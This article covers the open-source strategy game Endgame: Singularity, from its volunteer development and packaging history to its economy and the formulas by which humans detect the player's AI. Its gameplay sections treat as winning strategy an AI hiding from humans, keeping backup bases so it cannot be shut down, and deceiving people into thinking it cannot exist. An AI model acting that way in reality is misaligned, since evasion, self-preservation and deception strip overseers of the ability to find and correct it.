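# Endgame: Singularity, the open-source game in which you play an AI in hiding

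## What the game is and how volunteers built it

Endgame: Singularity is a free strategy game in which the player is an artificial intelligence that came into being by accident and must gain computing power without humans finding it. A programmer known as Evil Mr Henry released the first version in September 2005, and a changing group of volunteers has worked on it since, with one very long pause between releases. It runs on Linux, Windows and macOS. On the project's website, *Simulation of an AI*, the developers call it "a simulation of a true AI". They wrote it in Python and publish the source code, so anyone can look up exactly how the humans in the game catch the AI.

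"Singularity" in the title is short for "technological singularity", a hypothetical future point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence and change the world faster than people can follow. EBSCO's *Technological singularity* traces the idea to the 1950s and its popularity to the 1990s, and mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence could surpass human intelligence by 2045. Sceptics doubt that engineers can reproduce abilities that took millions of years to evolve. The game assumes that a singularity is possible and casts the player as the AI, whose goal, according to the games database MobyGames, is to become "The Singularity".

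### What the player sees and does

According to the README file that comes with *Endgame: Singularity*, a logic error involving recursion and self-modifying code has produced a "fledgling AI", which has to escape from its computer, then from the world and finally from the universe. The main screen is a map of the world that shows the name of each location where the player can build and the number of bases there. A base is any place where the AI runs, from stolen computer time to a facility off Earth. The player starts with a base that cannot take any new equipment. According to the README, this base is in North America, but since version 0.28 (May 2008) the game has picked the starting continent at random.

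The game runs on a clock, and players set its speed with the number keys, from 0 (paused) to 4 (fastest). A game in real time could last years, according to the description of *endgame-singularity (1.00)* on SlackBuilds, a site with build scripts for Slackware Linux.

CPU and cash limit what the player can do. CPU is the game's unit of computing power, and the player uses it for research, paid jobs, construction and upkeep. Cash comes from jobs and interest, and the player spends it on bases, equipment, research and upkeep. A technology is a research project that, once completed, unlocks bases, equipment, income or better concealment. The last technology, apotheosis, lets the AI escape the limits of the physical universe, and completing it is the only way to win.

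News media, scientists, covert agencies and the public may each find the AI. Each group has a detection chance for each base, the probability that it finds that base in a day. When a group discovers a base, the player loses it and the group's suspicion, its level of alarm, rises and then fades with time. If any group's suspicion reaches 100%, the player loses the game. Libregamewiki's *Endgame: Singularity* describes this as the whole of humanity hunting the AI down. During a grace period, nobody can discover a new base or, at the start of a game, the AI as a whole.

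The player also loses if the AI has no base left to run on. Bases fall into disrepair if the player cannot pay for their upkeep, and a base still under construction does not count. Since late 2019, the game has warned players who are down to their last base.

### A contest entry that nobody could lose

Evil Mr Henry wrote the game for the first PyWeek, a contest to make a game in Python within a week. The organiser, Richard Jones, announced on his blog, *Richard Jones' Log* (2005), that it would run from midnight UTC on 28 August 2005 to midnight UTC on 4 September. (Libregamewiki's *PyWeek* gives both dates one day earlier, perhaps because midnight UTC on a Sunday is still Saturday in America.) PyWeek's rules (2005) allowed people to enter alone or in teams and to use public libraries such as pygame, a set of Python tools for graphics and sound. Entrants could also use existing artwork,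 music and sound effects if the licences permitted it, but they had to write the game's own code from scratch during the week and hand in the source.

The entrants chose the theme, "Power", by vote. Jones had expected perhaps 30 entrants; about 100 signed up, and he counted 26 who finished. The entrants judged one another's games, and Jones announced the results on 18 September. *Dynamite* won overall, and *Pawns: Power vs Responsibility* won among individual entries. The contest's website had a page for an entrant named "evilmrhenry".

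The developers record what changed in each version, and usually who changed it, in *Changelog.txt*. They date the first release, version 0.10, to 3 September 2005, the last day of the contest, and had released six more versions by 12 September. Version 0.11 added saved games and 0.15 added paid jobs, but humans could not discover a base, and the player could not lose, until version 0.16 on 12 September. The game Evil Mr Henry submitted by the deadline must therefore have been about growth, with nobody to hide from. Version 0.20, on 14 September, showed suspicion on the screen, made it fade over time and gave each new base a grace period of 14 days.

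By then the project had a second author. Phil Bordelon first turns up in the changelog on 9 September, fixing spelling mistakes and a crash in 0.13. Ten days later he had renamed almost all of the technologies, and for version 0.22 he rewrote their descriptions to suit the new names. Much of the text that players read in those years is his. Evil Mr Henry meanwhile moved the game's text out of the code and into separate files, which translators could edit without touching the program, and a contributor called Borg[MDQ] supplied an Argentine Spanish version at once. That was 0.22, of 5 October 2005. (Libregamewiki lists it under 10 May 2005, months before the contest, which looks like 5 October with the day and month swapped.)

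Releases then slowed to one every few months. The early game kept the player's processor needlessly busy, and Bordelon fixed this in March 2006 with a new clock based on a patch from Adam Bark. Windows users could run version 0.25, released that August, without installing Python. A year later, Evil Mr Henry added difficulty levels and background music in 0.26. Max McCracken composed the soundtrack and released the project files from Psycle, the music program he used, so that others could take the tracks apart. He wrote more music for the next two versions, including pieces for winning and losing.

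### Two rewrites and a long silence

Brian Reid did most of the programming for version 0.27, which came out on 17 April 2008. It added random events that change conditions during a game, new equipment and technologies, and a display of the chance that humans would find a base the player was about to build. Reid left a research task for construction unfinished. It was in the menus but did nothing useful, and he wrote in the changelog, "Weird time code is blocking."

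Less than a month later, on 11 May, the project released version 0.28, largely the work of a newcomer, FunnyMan3595, who signs as "FM". It changed about half of the code. It made the continents differ from one another, added Australia and an introduction, and divided the requirements for construction into CPU to design a thing, cash to buy the parts and time to put it together. A new safety module caught most crashes and let the player save before quitting. FunnyMan3595 also reworked many of the detection rules. Version 0.30, released in January 2009, made even bigger changes, including a completely new graphics system. Players had previously given each base its own task. In 0.30, a base was either on or asleep, and the player divided the total CPU on one research screen.

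The developers wrote some changelog entries as if they were events in the game. For example, they described the map's day and night shading as the AI's discovery of "a network of light sensors around the globe". Translators added German and Swedish in version 0.28, French in 0.30 and Italian in 0.30a.

Releases then slowed. Version 0.30c, released on 11 June 2011, contained only Bordelon's fix for a crash under Python 2.7. The next release came almost eight and a half years later, on 7 December 2019.

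People kept working on the game in between but published no new versions. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the game's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub to 10 May 2012; the developers had previously tracked bugs on Google Code. A programmer called MestreLion made every part of the game translatable, let players change its look with themes, rebuilt the options screen and added a Brazilian Portuguese translation. Some players evidently ran this unfinished code, because the developers later had to write a fix for saved games from "0.31pre", a version they never released.

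### Version 1.0 and after

Two newer contributors, Xenega and nthykier, did much of the work that turned this into a release. The first alpha of version 1.0 came out in December 2019, with new bases and equipment and a late game rebalanced to take less repetition to finish. Evil Mr Henry shares the credit for the rebalancing. Xenega also reworked many of the screens so that players could see a base's full cost and risk before buying it.

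Rardiol and nthykier moved the game to Python 3, a change that was less visible but probably more urgent. Python's maintainers ended support for Python 2 on 1 January 2020, and Linux distributions were dropping programs that still needed it. Without the port, the game would have become steadily harder to install.

In the same alpha, nthykier changed the format of saved games from pickle to JSON, a plain-text data format, for security. Pickle is a Python module that writes a program's objects to a file and rebuilds them later. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out when loading it, so a saved game from a stranger could have run any code on the player's computer. The fix was incomplete because the game still loaded old saves through pickle, even when it was only listing them for the player. The developers accepted this to help people coming from 0.30c, and in 1.00 they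 added a button that converts old saves.

Version 1.00 followed on 2 July 2020. It added resizable windows, fifteen years into the project, but most of its many changes are fixes. More than a dozen of these address problems reported by one player, Wuzzy2, who also updated the German translation. Another contributor, gunchleoc, translated the game into Scottish Gaelic and resized text and screens for languages that need more room than English.

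Version 1.1 followed on 4 June 2025, after another pause of nearly five years. The changelog lists modest changes after 1.00, which presumably went into 1.1: a quick-save key, a list of saved games with the newest first, and a button that proposes the best available equipment for every empty slot in a base. The developers also removed an old copy of a translation library that had stopped working under Python 3.11.

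In 2026 the activity comes mostly from packagers, who prepare programs for particular operating systems. Arch Linux's *singularity 1.1-3* (2026) shows a new build on 26 March. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms had recorded 370 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, and 53 open issues. The stars show a respectable following for a game of this age, and the issues suggest that there is still plenty to fix.

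### Licences, packages and the name

PyWeek required entrants to submit their source code but let them keep ownership of it. Evil Mr Henry and his collaborators chose the GNU General Public License, version 2 or later, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the program as long as they pass on the same rights. The text, sounds and icons are under a Creative Commons licence with a similar condition. The map uses NASA's satellite pictures of the Earth, which are free of licensing fees.

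The package history kept by Debian (2025) shows how these licences affected the game's distribution. Debian is a Linux distribution whose volunteers admit only free software, by their own strict definition, to its main archive. Daniel Milstein packaged version 0.22 in November 2005. In October 2006 a new maintainer, Kari Pahula, moved the game's data into a separate non-free package and moved the program to "contrib", the area for free software that depends on something non-free. The data was then under version 2.5 of the Creative Commons licence, and the terms of a font called Acknowledge were in doubt. The developers moved the data to version 3.0 of the licence, and the font's designer, Brian Kent, told them by email that they could use it any way they wanted. Version 0.26 came out with the new terms on 9 August 2007, and Pahula recombined the two packages the next day.

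Debian's copy of 0.28 tried to write its error log to a system folder, so Pahula patched it to use the player's home folder. The developers included that patch and Debian's choice of font in 0.28a, so he could delete his own versions. Joey Hess, Josh Triplett and other people outside the core team appear in the changelog for one suggestion or bug report each.

Distributions mattered most during the project's long quiet period. Debian received no new upload of the game between December 2011 and December 2019, but its users could install version 0.30c throughout. FreeBSD, openSUSE, Ubuntu and Gentoo have also packaged the game. Packagers make small repairs too. For example, the build file from Gentoo (2025) adds a patch for version 2 of NumPy, the numerical library the game depends on. Third parties adapted the game for Android and the iPhone around 2012, under the name *Endgame: Singularity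 II*. Despite the numeral, it is not a sequel by the original team.

The game's full title is Endgame: Singularity, but the program is called "singularity", as are its packages in Debian, Arch and Gentoo. FreeBSD, openSUSE and SlackBuilds use "endgame-singularity", which avoids a clash with Singularity, a well-known tool for running software on computing clusters. Gentoo does not let users install the game and the tool on the same machine.

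## How the AI grows: computing power, money and research

The AI grows by doing paid jobs and spending the money on more bases and processors. The player puts part of the increased CPU into research, which can lead to better-paid jobs and faster processors. The cycle then repeats with more CPU, and each unit may also earn more.

Prices from May 2012, when 0.30c was the latest release, give an idea of how fast the AI can grow (Tetar, 2012, in *Game-play*, a thread on the developers' mailing list). Menial jobs, available from the start, paid 5 in cash per day for each unit of CPU. A technology called Personal Identification led to basic jobs, which paid 300% more, or 20. A data centre supplied 35 CPU, cost 1,500 and took a day to set up. On basic jobs it earned 35 × 20 = 700 a day, so it repaid its price in a little over two days.

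Suppose the AI has one data centre and no cash, does only basic jobs, and orders as many new data centres as it can afford at the end of each day. This example ignores upkeep, interest, the CPU needed for construction, and the humans.

| End of day | Data centres running | Total CPU | Cash earned per day from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35 | 700 |
| 4 | 2 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 3 | 105 | 2,100 |
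| 8 | 6 | 210 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 10 | 350 | 7,000 |

The second data centre takes four days, mostly because the AI has to save up for it. After that, the number doubles about every two and a third days. At the menial rate of 5, each doubling would take about seven days, and the AI would have only two data centres on day 10. So one cheap piece of research triples the speed of growth, and Tetar complained that players who did not know about it were at a heavy disadvantage.

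The game's maker wanted this acceleration. In January 2007, in a thread that JWFokker (2007) started on the Penny Arcade gaming forums, a player who had just won described new research arriving "in weeks, then days, then hours". Another poster replied, "That's the theme I was working towards. Quite beautiful when it works." This poster had joined the thread after noticing a spike in traffic to the game's website, was offering to answer questions and take suggestions, and was almost certainly Evil Mr Henry, whose site hosted the game.

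Hardly anyone builds as many data centres as the table suggests, because every extra base gives the humans another chance to find one. Koppie (2010), who described a hard-won victory on the players' mailing list, rarely had more than two bases running on Earth. A player with so few bases needs more CPU from each, and warehouses can provide it. In 2012, a small warehouse with 25 ordinary PCs cost 27,500 in cash and took four days' work. It supplied only 25 CPU, at about 26 times the price of a data centre per unit. But the player can replace the PCs as research makes better processors available, and the old machines keep running until the new ones are ready. With better processors, Koppie could earn the price of a replacement warehouse in a day instead of weeks.

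### Paying for construction

Since version 0.28, construction has required CPU, cash and labor, the game's word for building time. The data files list them in the order cash, CPU, time. Charlie Nolan, the developer who signs as FM, explained this to players in a thread begun by mordant23 (2012), *Thanks for the game!*. Upkeep uses the same kind of list, but its last figure is always zero because a time requirement makes no sense for upkeep.

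Version 0.30 added the rule that the AI must spend all three in roughly equal proportion, and applied it to research too. Take the time capsule, a tiny hidden base that cost 2,500,000 in cash and 2,500 in CPU in 2012. By the time the AI has paid half of the cash, it should also have done about half of the design work, and about half of the building time should have passed. If cash runs short, the whole project slows down. A very rich AI gains less than one might expect, because it still has to wait for the labor. (Some technologies do shorten building times.)

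Tetar wanted to cut the capsule's cash price to a tenth and multiply the CPU time it requires by thirty, arguing that the AI builds such things itself and should mainly need computing power to make them. Phil Bordelon was unsure and said he no longer played enough to judge.

Because payment is gradual, players can also start things they cannot afford. Koppie did this more than once with the most expensive base in the game, then lost other bases to the humans halfway through and had no money left to replace them.

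### One pool of CPU

In the Penny Arcade thread, a player asked how to divide CPU among several research tasks. At the time, each base worked on one task, so players had to assign the tasks to different bases. Version 0.28 added a task called the CPU pool, which covered upkeep, construction and jobs. Under the shared system in version 0.30, the player assigns CPU to technologies, jobs or the pool, and any unassigned CPU also goes to the pool.

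In Debian's copy of version 0.30b, the file *player.py* sets the order in which the game spends the AI's cash and CPU. CPU assigned to jobs earns cash first. The program then pays the cash part of upkeep and carries out research. The CPU pool supplies the CPU part of upkeep, then new bases, then new equipment, and any remaining CPU does paid jobs. If there was too little cash for upkeep, the program tries again with the earnings from these last jobs. A base whose upkeep is still unmet has a 1.5% chance per day of being lost.

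This system uses all CPU except at sleeping bases, but if a player assigns it all to research, none is left in the pool, so construction stops and bases begin to decay. Some players don't notice this at first. mordant23, who had just won on normal difficulty, had taken a while to understand how construction uses CPU. In 2007, a player who reported that the game sometimes stopped building new bases was told to check for free CPU: "People tend not to notice that part..."

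If losing a base leaves the AI with less computing power than the player has assigned, the game cuts the amount given to every task by the same percentage.

### Why the AI has to leave the cities, and then the Earth

CPU earns the same money anywhere, but some research is too dangerous to do near people. In version 0.30b, each location has a safety level, and the program keeps five totals of the AI's CPU, one for each level of danger from 0 to 4. The CPU of a base at a location with safety level 2 counts towards the totals for dangers 0, 1 and 2, so it can't contribute to research on a technology with danger 3.

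The player with the quantum computers ran into an early version of this rule. They still could not research fusion reactors or pressure domes, both fairly old technologies by that stage, and the game kept reporting that the research was too dangerous for some of the idle machines.

The descriptions in Debian's *bases_en_US.dat*, also from 0.30b, are written in the AI's own voice and give the in-story reasons. The AI places a scientific outpost as far from Earth as is practical so that it can do its riskier experiments there. The last base, the Reality Bubble, is outside the universe and is safe for "experiments that may destroy reality".

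Even an AI with a fortune and a warehouse on every continent must expand to more remote locations to win, because the remaining technologies need CPU there. Building remote bases also requires research, so the player alternates between researching how to build farther out and using each new base for the next round of research. In late December 2019, in the second alpha of version 1.0, the developers barred research on several key technologies in urban areas and made Antarctica as safe as the ocean, which allowed some research that had previously been too dangerous there.

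### One game from start to finish

In version 0.30b, the AI's first acquisitions are small. "Stolen computer time" is one hijacked machine with 1 CPU, though with luck it may be a gaming PC. "Server access" is rented time on a commercial machine and provides 10 CPU. A data centre provides 35 CPU, but the AI needs a fake ID to get through the paperwork.

Warehouses come next, and a large one requires a better fake ID. In January 2007 a small warehouse held 25 processors and a large one 65. Koppie waited to have 60,000 in the bank before trying a small one. The AI can build on any continent, though construction is faster on some. Koppie mostly ignored those differences and moved from continent to continent to avoid the humans.

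The remote places on Earth come next. Undersea laboratories get a research bonus from their surroundings. A covert base blends into the scenery and is meant as a backup. A time capsule is a small computer with 1 CPU and a satellite link, so it does almost nothing except keep the AI alive if everything else is lost. Koppie kept a bunker and a time capsule in Antarctica, where they might sit undisturbed for months, and never built in the ocean.

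On the Moon, the AI digs its base out as a series of caverns, and the base can be very large because there are no neighbours. Koppie always had at least two Moon bases, because paying for the Reality Bubble would otherwise take too long. It costs 8 trillion, more than 130 million times the savings that had been enough to start building a warehouse.

The scientific outpost is farther out, and beyond it is the Reality Bubble, where the AI can win by researching apotheosis. Upkeep then drops to zero, and nobody can discover the AI any more.

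If players leave the game running after they have won, the money keeps growing. One player, who had already noticed that the AI had more money than exists in the world, reported in the Penny Arcade thread that it owned 4 million quadrillion dollars. The game's maker replied that "money" also stands for various other resources, but admitted that the idea needed work, since nobody should be earning interest on "unobtainium reserves". (Unobtainium is a joke name for any impossibly rare material.) His explanation makes sense for bases on the Moon and beyond, where nobody can sell the AI anything.

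### When growth made the game too easy

The acceleration that Evil Mr Henry was aiming for had the awkward side effect of making the late game easy. "Once you hit quantum computers, you've pretty much won," a player wrote in the same thread. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Endgame*, a wiki page for players' opinions, lists the quantum computers as a "game-breaker". It says that one third-generation machine has more computing power than two large warehouses full of first-generation ones. A warehouse holds 65 processors, so two hold 130. Most research then takes hours, sometimes minutes. The page adds that the machines solve only the problems of CPU and cash, and that humans can still find the AI.

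MestreLion, who was working on the game's code in 2012 and also played it a lot, gave the fullest diagnosis in the thread Tetar had started. In MestreLion's view, the early game flowed well up to clusters, the best processors before quantum computers, and intermediate jobs. A "gigantic" gap followed, because the next processor, Quantum Mark I, and the next grade of work, expert jobs, were extremely far away, and everything else was too expensive to research in the meantime. A player who reached either of them had "basically won". All the remaining technologies took a few hours, and the player only had to avoid mistakes on the long way from the Moon to the Reality Bubble.

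This happens partly because prices are fixed while the player's resources compound, so CPU and cash eventually become plentiful. Labor is then the main constraint, and adding processors does little to reduce it. The player has no interesting decisions left and waits for things to be built. The sudden jump from clusters to quantum computers was a separate fault, which developers could correct by changing some numbers.

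When the game was almost seven years old, Tetar suggested a new technology, physical cosmology, which the AI would have to research on the Moon before it could build second-generation quantum computers. He also proposed tripling the power of the ordinary PC and doubling the pay for menial jobs. Bordelon liked the last idea, but said the team had done little balancing because the game was "still pretty incomplete" and later changes might upset the balance again.

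The first alpha of version 1.0 made the late game less repetitive and narrowed the gap between the middle and late processors. According to *Changelog.txt*, Xenega rebalanced every processor, making the middle ones much better value and the late ones considerably weaker. New bases made the step from the early game to the middle game smaller. The developers have listed no comparable overhaul of the processors since then.

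They also applied the new figures to old saved games, so someone who had stopped playing 0.30c just short of victory could load that game in the new version and presumably find the AI's best computers much less powerful.

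## How humans find the AI: detection and suspicion

Each of the four groups searches for the AI separately. When a group finds a base, it becomes more suspicious and therefore more likely to find the AI's other bases. Most of the game's difficulty comes from this feedback loop.

Most of the rules are in the files of version 0.30b, from July 2010, which Debian publishes. The formula for a single base comes from version 0.28a, which is two years older, but *Changelog.txt* lists no change to it between the two versions.

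### The chance of finding one base

Evil Mr Henry, Bordelon and colleagues (2008), in *base.py*, give each type of base a starting chance for each group and multiply it by several factors:

*P* = *p* × (1 + *S*) × *T* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*) × *L* × *A*

- *P* is one group's daily detection chance for one base.
- *p* is the starting chance for that type of base and that group.
- *S* is the group's suspicion, from 0 (none) to 1 (100%).
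- *T* is the technology factor, which is 1 at the start of a Normal game and falls as the AI researches concealment.
- *r* and *s* are the reductions from the base's reactor and its security equipment, or 0 if it has neither.
- *L* depends on the location.
- *A* is ½ if the base is asleep and 1 otherwise.

For example, a base might have a 2% starting chance of being detected by covert agencies, whose suspicion is 50%. If research has cut *T* to 0.8, *L* is 1.2 and the base has no special equipment, the chance of detection is 2% × 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 2.88% a day. Putting the base to sleep would halve that to 1.44%.

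The program stores percentages as whole numbers, in hundredths of a percentage point. According to a comment in Debian's *g.py*, 10 means 0.10%, so 10,000 means 100%. The same file converts a daily chance into the chance for a shorter time *t*, measured in days, as 1 − (1 − *P*)^*t*. A 3% chance per day becomes about 0.13% per hour, and the speed of the game makes no difference to the risk. (In January 2007, the program still made its random draws once a day, at midnight.)

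FunnyMan3595 (2008) wrote the location factor in *location.py*. It is 1.2 where humans made their latest discovery, 1.1 where they made the one before, and 1.32 if both were in the same place. This penalty doesn't wear off with time, and it moves only when humans find a base somewhere else. The game also randomly gives one continent a stealth bonus, which divides the chance of discovery by 1.2, and another a penalty, which multiplies it by 1.2. Version 1.00 kept these multipliers.

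The formula does not include the number of processors in a base. In the thread JWFokker started, a player was indignant that humans had taken away an empty warehouse, and the game's maker suggested they had seen some interesting robotics inside. Players benefit from filling a warehouse quickly and continuing to upgrade it, since better processors add no risk.

### How quickly each group forgets

On Normal difficulty, a discovery adds 10 percentage points to the suspicion of the group that made it. The program checks each base separately and stops at the first group that finds it, so the discovery doesn't affect the other groups. The player loses if any group's suspicion exceeds 100%. Bases that the player destroys or that fall into disrepair raise no suspicion.

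Every midnight, each group's suspicion falls by a fixed share of its current level, or by 0.01 percentage points if that is more. The program rounds the reduction down to a hundredth of a point, which considerably slows the decline as suspicion nears zero.

| Group | Share forgotten per day | Days to fall from 100% to 50% | Days to fall from 10% to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2% | 35 | 225 |
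| News media | 1.5% | 46 | 280 |
| Scientists | 1% | 70 | 380 |
| Covert agencies | 0.5% | 140 | 615 |

In version 0.24 (July 2006), at the suggestion of a player called Ticho, the developers made the amount of suspicion a group forgets each day proportional to its current suspicion. The rule is linear, although the changelog and a comment in the code both call it "quadratic". Before that, suspicion presumably fell by the same amount each day. The new rule helps an AI in serious trouble, because a group at 90% calms down nine times as fast as one at 10%. It also makes a clean record very hard to recover, and a good player may win before covert agencies have completely forgotten one discovery.

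### Why suspicion spirals

Players in the 2007 thread complained about detection. One player could keep the other groups under control but always lost to the covert agencies. Another found research too slow when the AI kept a low profile, and the risk of detection then rose as humans became more aware. A third thought most people would give up because they could not get past day 200.

The formulas explain the complaints. Suppose one group's daily chances of finding each base add up to *Q* when it has no suspicion. On Normal, its suspicion rises by an average of 0.1 × *Q* × (1 + *S*) a day and falls by *d* × *S*, where *d* is the share it forgets. The two are equal when

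*S* = 0.1*Q* / (*d* − 0.1*Q*)

For covert agencies, *d* is 0.005. If *Q* is 1%, their suspicion settles at about 25%, and if *Q* is 2%, it settles at 67%. At 2.5% it settles at 100%, and above that it keeps rising until the AI loses. The corresponding limits are 5% for scientists, 7.5% for news media and 10% for the public. These figures are averages, but actual suspicion jumps by 10 points at a time, so a run of bad luck can make an AI lose even if it stays well within the limits.

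One player in the thread survived for a long time on three stolen computers and got covert suspicion down to 30%, but no lower. Covert agencies had a 0.75% chance of discovering each machine. At the rate of forgetting in version 0.30b, three such machines would hold suspicion at about 45%, so a floor like this is expected. The player also kept the machines idle, which probably didn't help, because idle bases didn't become harder to find until version 0.27.

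Since version 0.30, the game has done a similar calculation for the player. It estimates how fast each group's suspicion is changing and sorts the result into four danger levels. The highest level applies if suspicion is rising by more than 1 point a day or would reach 100% within ten days.

### A few large bases or many small ones

In 2007, the game's maker advised players to build large bases, using warehouses as an example. A small warehouse with 25 processors had a total detection chance of 3.50% a day across all groups, while a large one with 65 processors had a 5.50% chance.

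The AI needs 13 small warehouses or 5 large ones to hold 325 processors. If suspicion stays constant, humans will discover an average of 13 × 0.035 = 0.46 small warehouses a day, or one every 2.2 days. With large warehouses, the average is 5 × 0.055 = 0.28 a day, or one every 3.6 days.

The AI loses more processors each time humans discover a large warehouse, though. The AI with small warehouses loses about 11 processors a day on average, and the one with large warehouses about 18. The advice was still sound, because large warehouses keep suspicion lower and a rich AI can replace processors much faster than humans forget.

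In practice, suspicion would change over time. The limits for the four groups on Normal add up to 25% a day, and even the five large warehouses exceed that, at 27.5%. If the 2007 chances applied under the rules of 0.30b, both AIs would eventually lose unless they took steps to conceal themselves.

Koppie, playing on Ultra Hard, preferred small warehouses. This makes sense for someone who runs only two or three bases at a time, because the number of bases is then fixed and the smaller chance of detection per base matters more. With good enough processors, 25 are plenty.

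### Ways to lie low

Concealment research permanently lowers *T* at every base, but rising suspicion can offset it. A player in the 2007 thread had researched four such technologies and reported that humans still found bases just as often. If research cuts the chance of discovery by 30% while suspicion climbs from zero to 60%, the result is 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times the original chance.

One of these technologies, the Impossibility Theorem, convinces humans that an AI like the player's cannot exist. Koppie tried to win without it, reasoning that hiding from humanity was acceptable but lying to it was not.

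Reactors and security equipment protect only the base that has them. The game's maker told players to develop good autonomous vehicles first, because the AI would not want humans working on such things. Version 0.28 added warning signs to keep curious people away.

Putting a base to sleep halves its risk of detection but leaves the AI with less computing power, and a base can't sleep while the AI is building something there. In version 1.00, a base under construction counts as "offline", which for now has the same effect as sleep.

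Bases at remote sites start with a low chance of discovery. In 2007 a time capsule in Antarctica had only a 0.1% chance a day. Even so, one player lost ten lunar bases in a row. The covert agencies stop mattering off the Earth, according to advice in the thread that almost certainly came from the game's maker. Scientists still matter there, and an old definition of the Reality Bubble, left as a comment in *g.py*, gives them a 2.5% chance a day of finding a base outside the universe.

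The most drastic response to suspicion is to destroy one's own bases, which players have been able to do since version 0.23 (March 2006). One player who was trying to pay for a Reality Bubble kept running into high suspicion among scientists. Each time, the player destroyed everything except two time capsules and waited for the scientists to calm down. The second capsule was a backup in case humans found the first.

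Koppie combined several of these methods. When any group's suspicion became critical (75% or more in 0.30b), Koppie switched to small bases such as stolen computers and waited. Koppie had the AI research concealment when suspicion was high, and earn money and work on processors when it was low. Koppie also left two small bases running beside a new warehouse, hoping that humans would find one of those instead.

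The decoys cannot have diverted attention from the warehouse as intended, because the program makes a separate random draw for each base. A group that finds a decoy also becomes more suspicious, and so more likely to find the warehouse. The spare bases were still worth having because the AI could survive on them after losing the warehouse.

### The first 23 days

At the start of a game, nobody can find the AI until day 23. A player in the 2007 thread took advantage of this by pausing the clock, ordering ten more servers, doing menial jobs until the AI had 800 in cash, and then researching stealth, intrusion and stock manipulation. This took until about day 22. The player then destroyed nine servers and kept two.

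Another player bought ten servers, then ten more, and destroyed them all on day 22. Any number of bases was safe until people started looking, so the best opening was to build as many as possible and destroy them just before then. The first player called this "abusing" the timer, but could not get far without it and had no idea how to survive the spiral that followed.

The game's maker seems to have been happy for players to hurry. Someone told a player who was trying to keep a low profile, "Dude, you're a Singularity. Rush," and added that after a few hundred days the AI should be bending space and time to its will.

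Version 0.28 (May 2008) limited the trick by ending the initial grace period early for players who build too much. In 0.30b, the grace period ends on Normal when the AI has more than ten finished bases, and the 2007 recipe produced eleven. On harder levels, a single data centre also ends it. Once over, the grace period never returns. Easy allows a hundred bases, although TV Tropes describes the ten-base limit as applying on every level except the easiest.

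In 2010 Koppie still used a smaller version of the opening in Ultra Hard games, starting with a stack of servers, researching the basics and some concealment, and destroying all but two bases when the 23 days were up. Koppie described the limit as staying under 100 CPU. This followed from the real rule, because the university computer the AI starts on supplies 1 CPU and nine servers supply 10 each, for a total of 91.

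Each new base also has its own grace period, which the developers changed several times to remove loopholes. In version 0.20 it was a flat 14 days, and from 0.22 onwards those days began when the base was finished. Until 0.23, humans could never find an unfinished base, however long the player left it that way. By 2007, a finished base was safe for as long as it had taken to build.

In version 0.28a, a new base on Normal difficulty is safe from detection for twice its planned building time, counted from the start of construction. If the AI runs short of CPU or cash, construction falls behind and humans may find the base before it is ready. The planned time doesn't include installing processors, which helps to explain why Koppie often lost warehouses before filling them.

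### Hidden figures and random events

Version 0.27 introduced a display of exact risks. Less than a month later, version 0.28 hid both detection chances and suspicion until the AI had researched certain technologies, so the player had to spend CPU to learn how much danger the AI was in.

On the two easiest levels the AI starts with a technology called Socioanalytics, and on Very Easy it also has the advanced version. The first presumably shows rounded figures and the second exact ones, since the code can do both. Rounding to the nearest percent makes a base with a 0.5% chance of discovery appear to have none.

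Random events, also new in 0.27, made the humans less predictable. In 0.30b each event has its own daily chance of happening, at most one happens at a time, and none happens during the initial grace period. Originally, their effects never expired and some events could recur. According to the changelog for the first alpha of version 1.0, this could make the game almost impossible or make the affected group harmless. In that version, the effects of two of the recurring events wear off.

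### Difficulty levels

In a thread started by mordant23, Charlie Nolan (FunnyMan3595) said that the original hardest difficulty level was trivial for anyone who understood the game. He adjusted the levels so that Very Easy was for beginners, Normal for people who knew the basics, Ultra Hard for experts and Impossible for "masochists". The settings in 0.30b show how he adjusted them.

| Level | Technology factor at start | Suspicion added per discovery | Grace period of a new base, in building times | What ends the initial grace period early |
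|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | 0.7 | 10 points | 4 | Nothing |
| Easy | 0.9 | 10 points | 3 | More than 100 bases |
| Normal | 1.0 | 10 points | 2 | More than 10 bases |
| Hard | 1.1 | 15 points | 1.8 | More than 10 bases, or a data centre |
| Ultra Hard | 1.3 | 20 points | 1.5 | More than 10 bases, or a data centre |
| Impossible | 1.5 | 20 points | 1 | More than 1 base, or a data centre |

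The effects of these changes multiply. On Normal, covert agencies' starting chances of detection can total 2.5% before suspicion grows uncontrollably. On Ultra Hard, each discovery counts double and the chances are 30% higher, so the limit drops to just under 1%. Five discoveries by the same group in quick succession leave the AI close to losing.

On Impossible, a base loses its protection at the moment it should be finished. According to a comment in the code, players can still get "a useful number of bases" before the initial grace period ends, and the limit of one is meant to prevent this. Nolan pointed out that players can get around the limit by destroying the old base and building a new one in the same moment, but they must first earn 100 in cash. The AI starts an Impossible game with no money, compared with 1,000 on Normal, and its one CPU earns 5 a day from menial jobs, so saving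 up takes 20 of the 23 days.

mordant23 was preparing for Impossible with the help of a guide that another player had written. Nolan thought it was pretty good but said that its calculations relied too much on averages. He had managed to lie low successfully at the start, and had also lost to a string of discoveries later on, probably in the same game. In his view the AI isn't safe until it has at least two time capsules, "and maybe not even then". He wanted a player who made almost no mistakes to win 90% of games on Ultra Hard and 10% on Impossible.

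## The game's picture of AI takeover, compared with other games

The blurb for *Endgame* on GamingOnLinux, a gaming news site, opens with "Created by accident, all who find you will destroy you." Both halves are assumptions, and the rules contain four more: the AI is a single agent, it wants to survive and grow, it cannot negotiate, and it wins by leaving humanity behind. The developers don't argue for these assumptions, but players have to accept them because the rules allow no alternative.

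### What the rules assume

The AI has no owner. None of the four groups that look for it is a company or laboratory that built it, knows what it can do and could switch it off. A laboratory that had built an AI on purpose would have logs, and presumably staff who read them, but the humans in the game start out knowing nothing. The rules represent this with a period of 23 days at the start when nobody can find the AI. In the thread JWFokker started, someone who was probably the game's maker explained that people first notice traces of the AI after that.

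The AI is also one mind, however many machines it runs on. Its bases share their CPU, and no part of the AI can disagree or lose contact with another. When humans find a base, the AI loses computing power but none of its technologies. The whole AI can survive in a time capsule, even if it was running on a warehouse full of quantum computers the day before.

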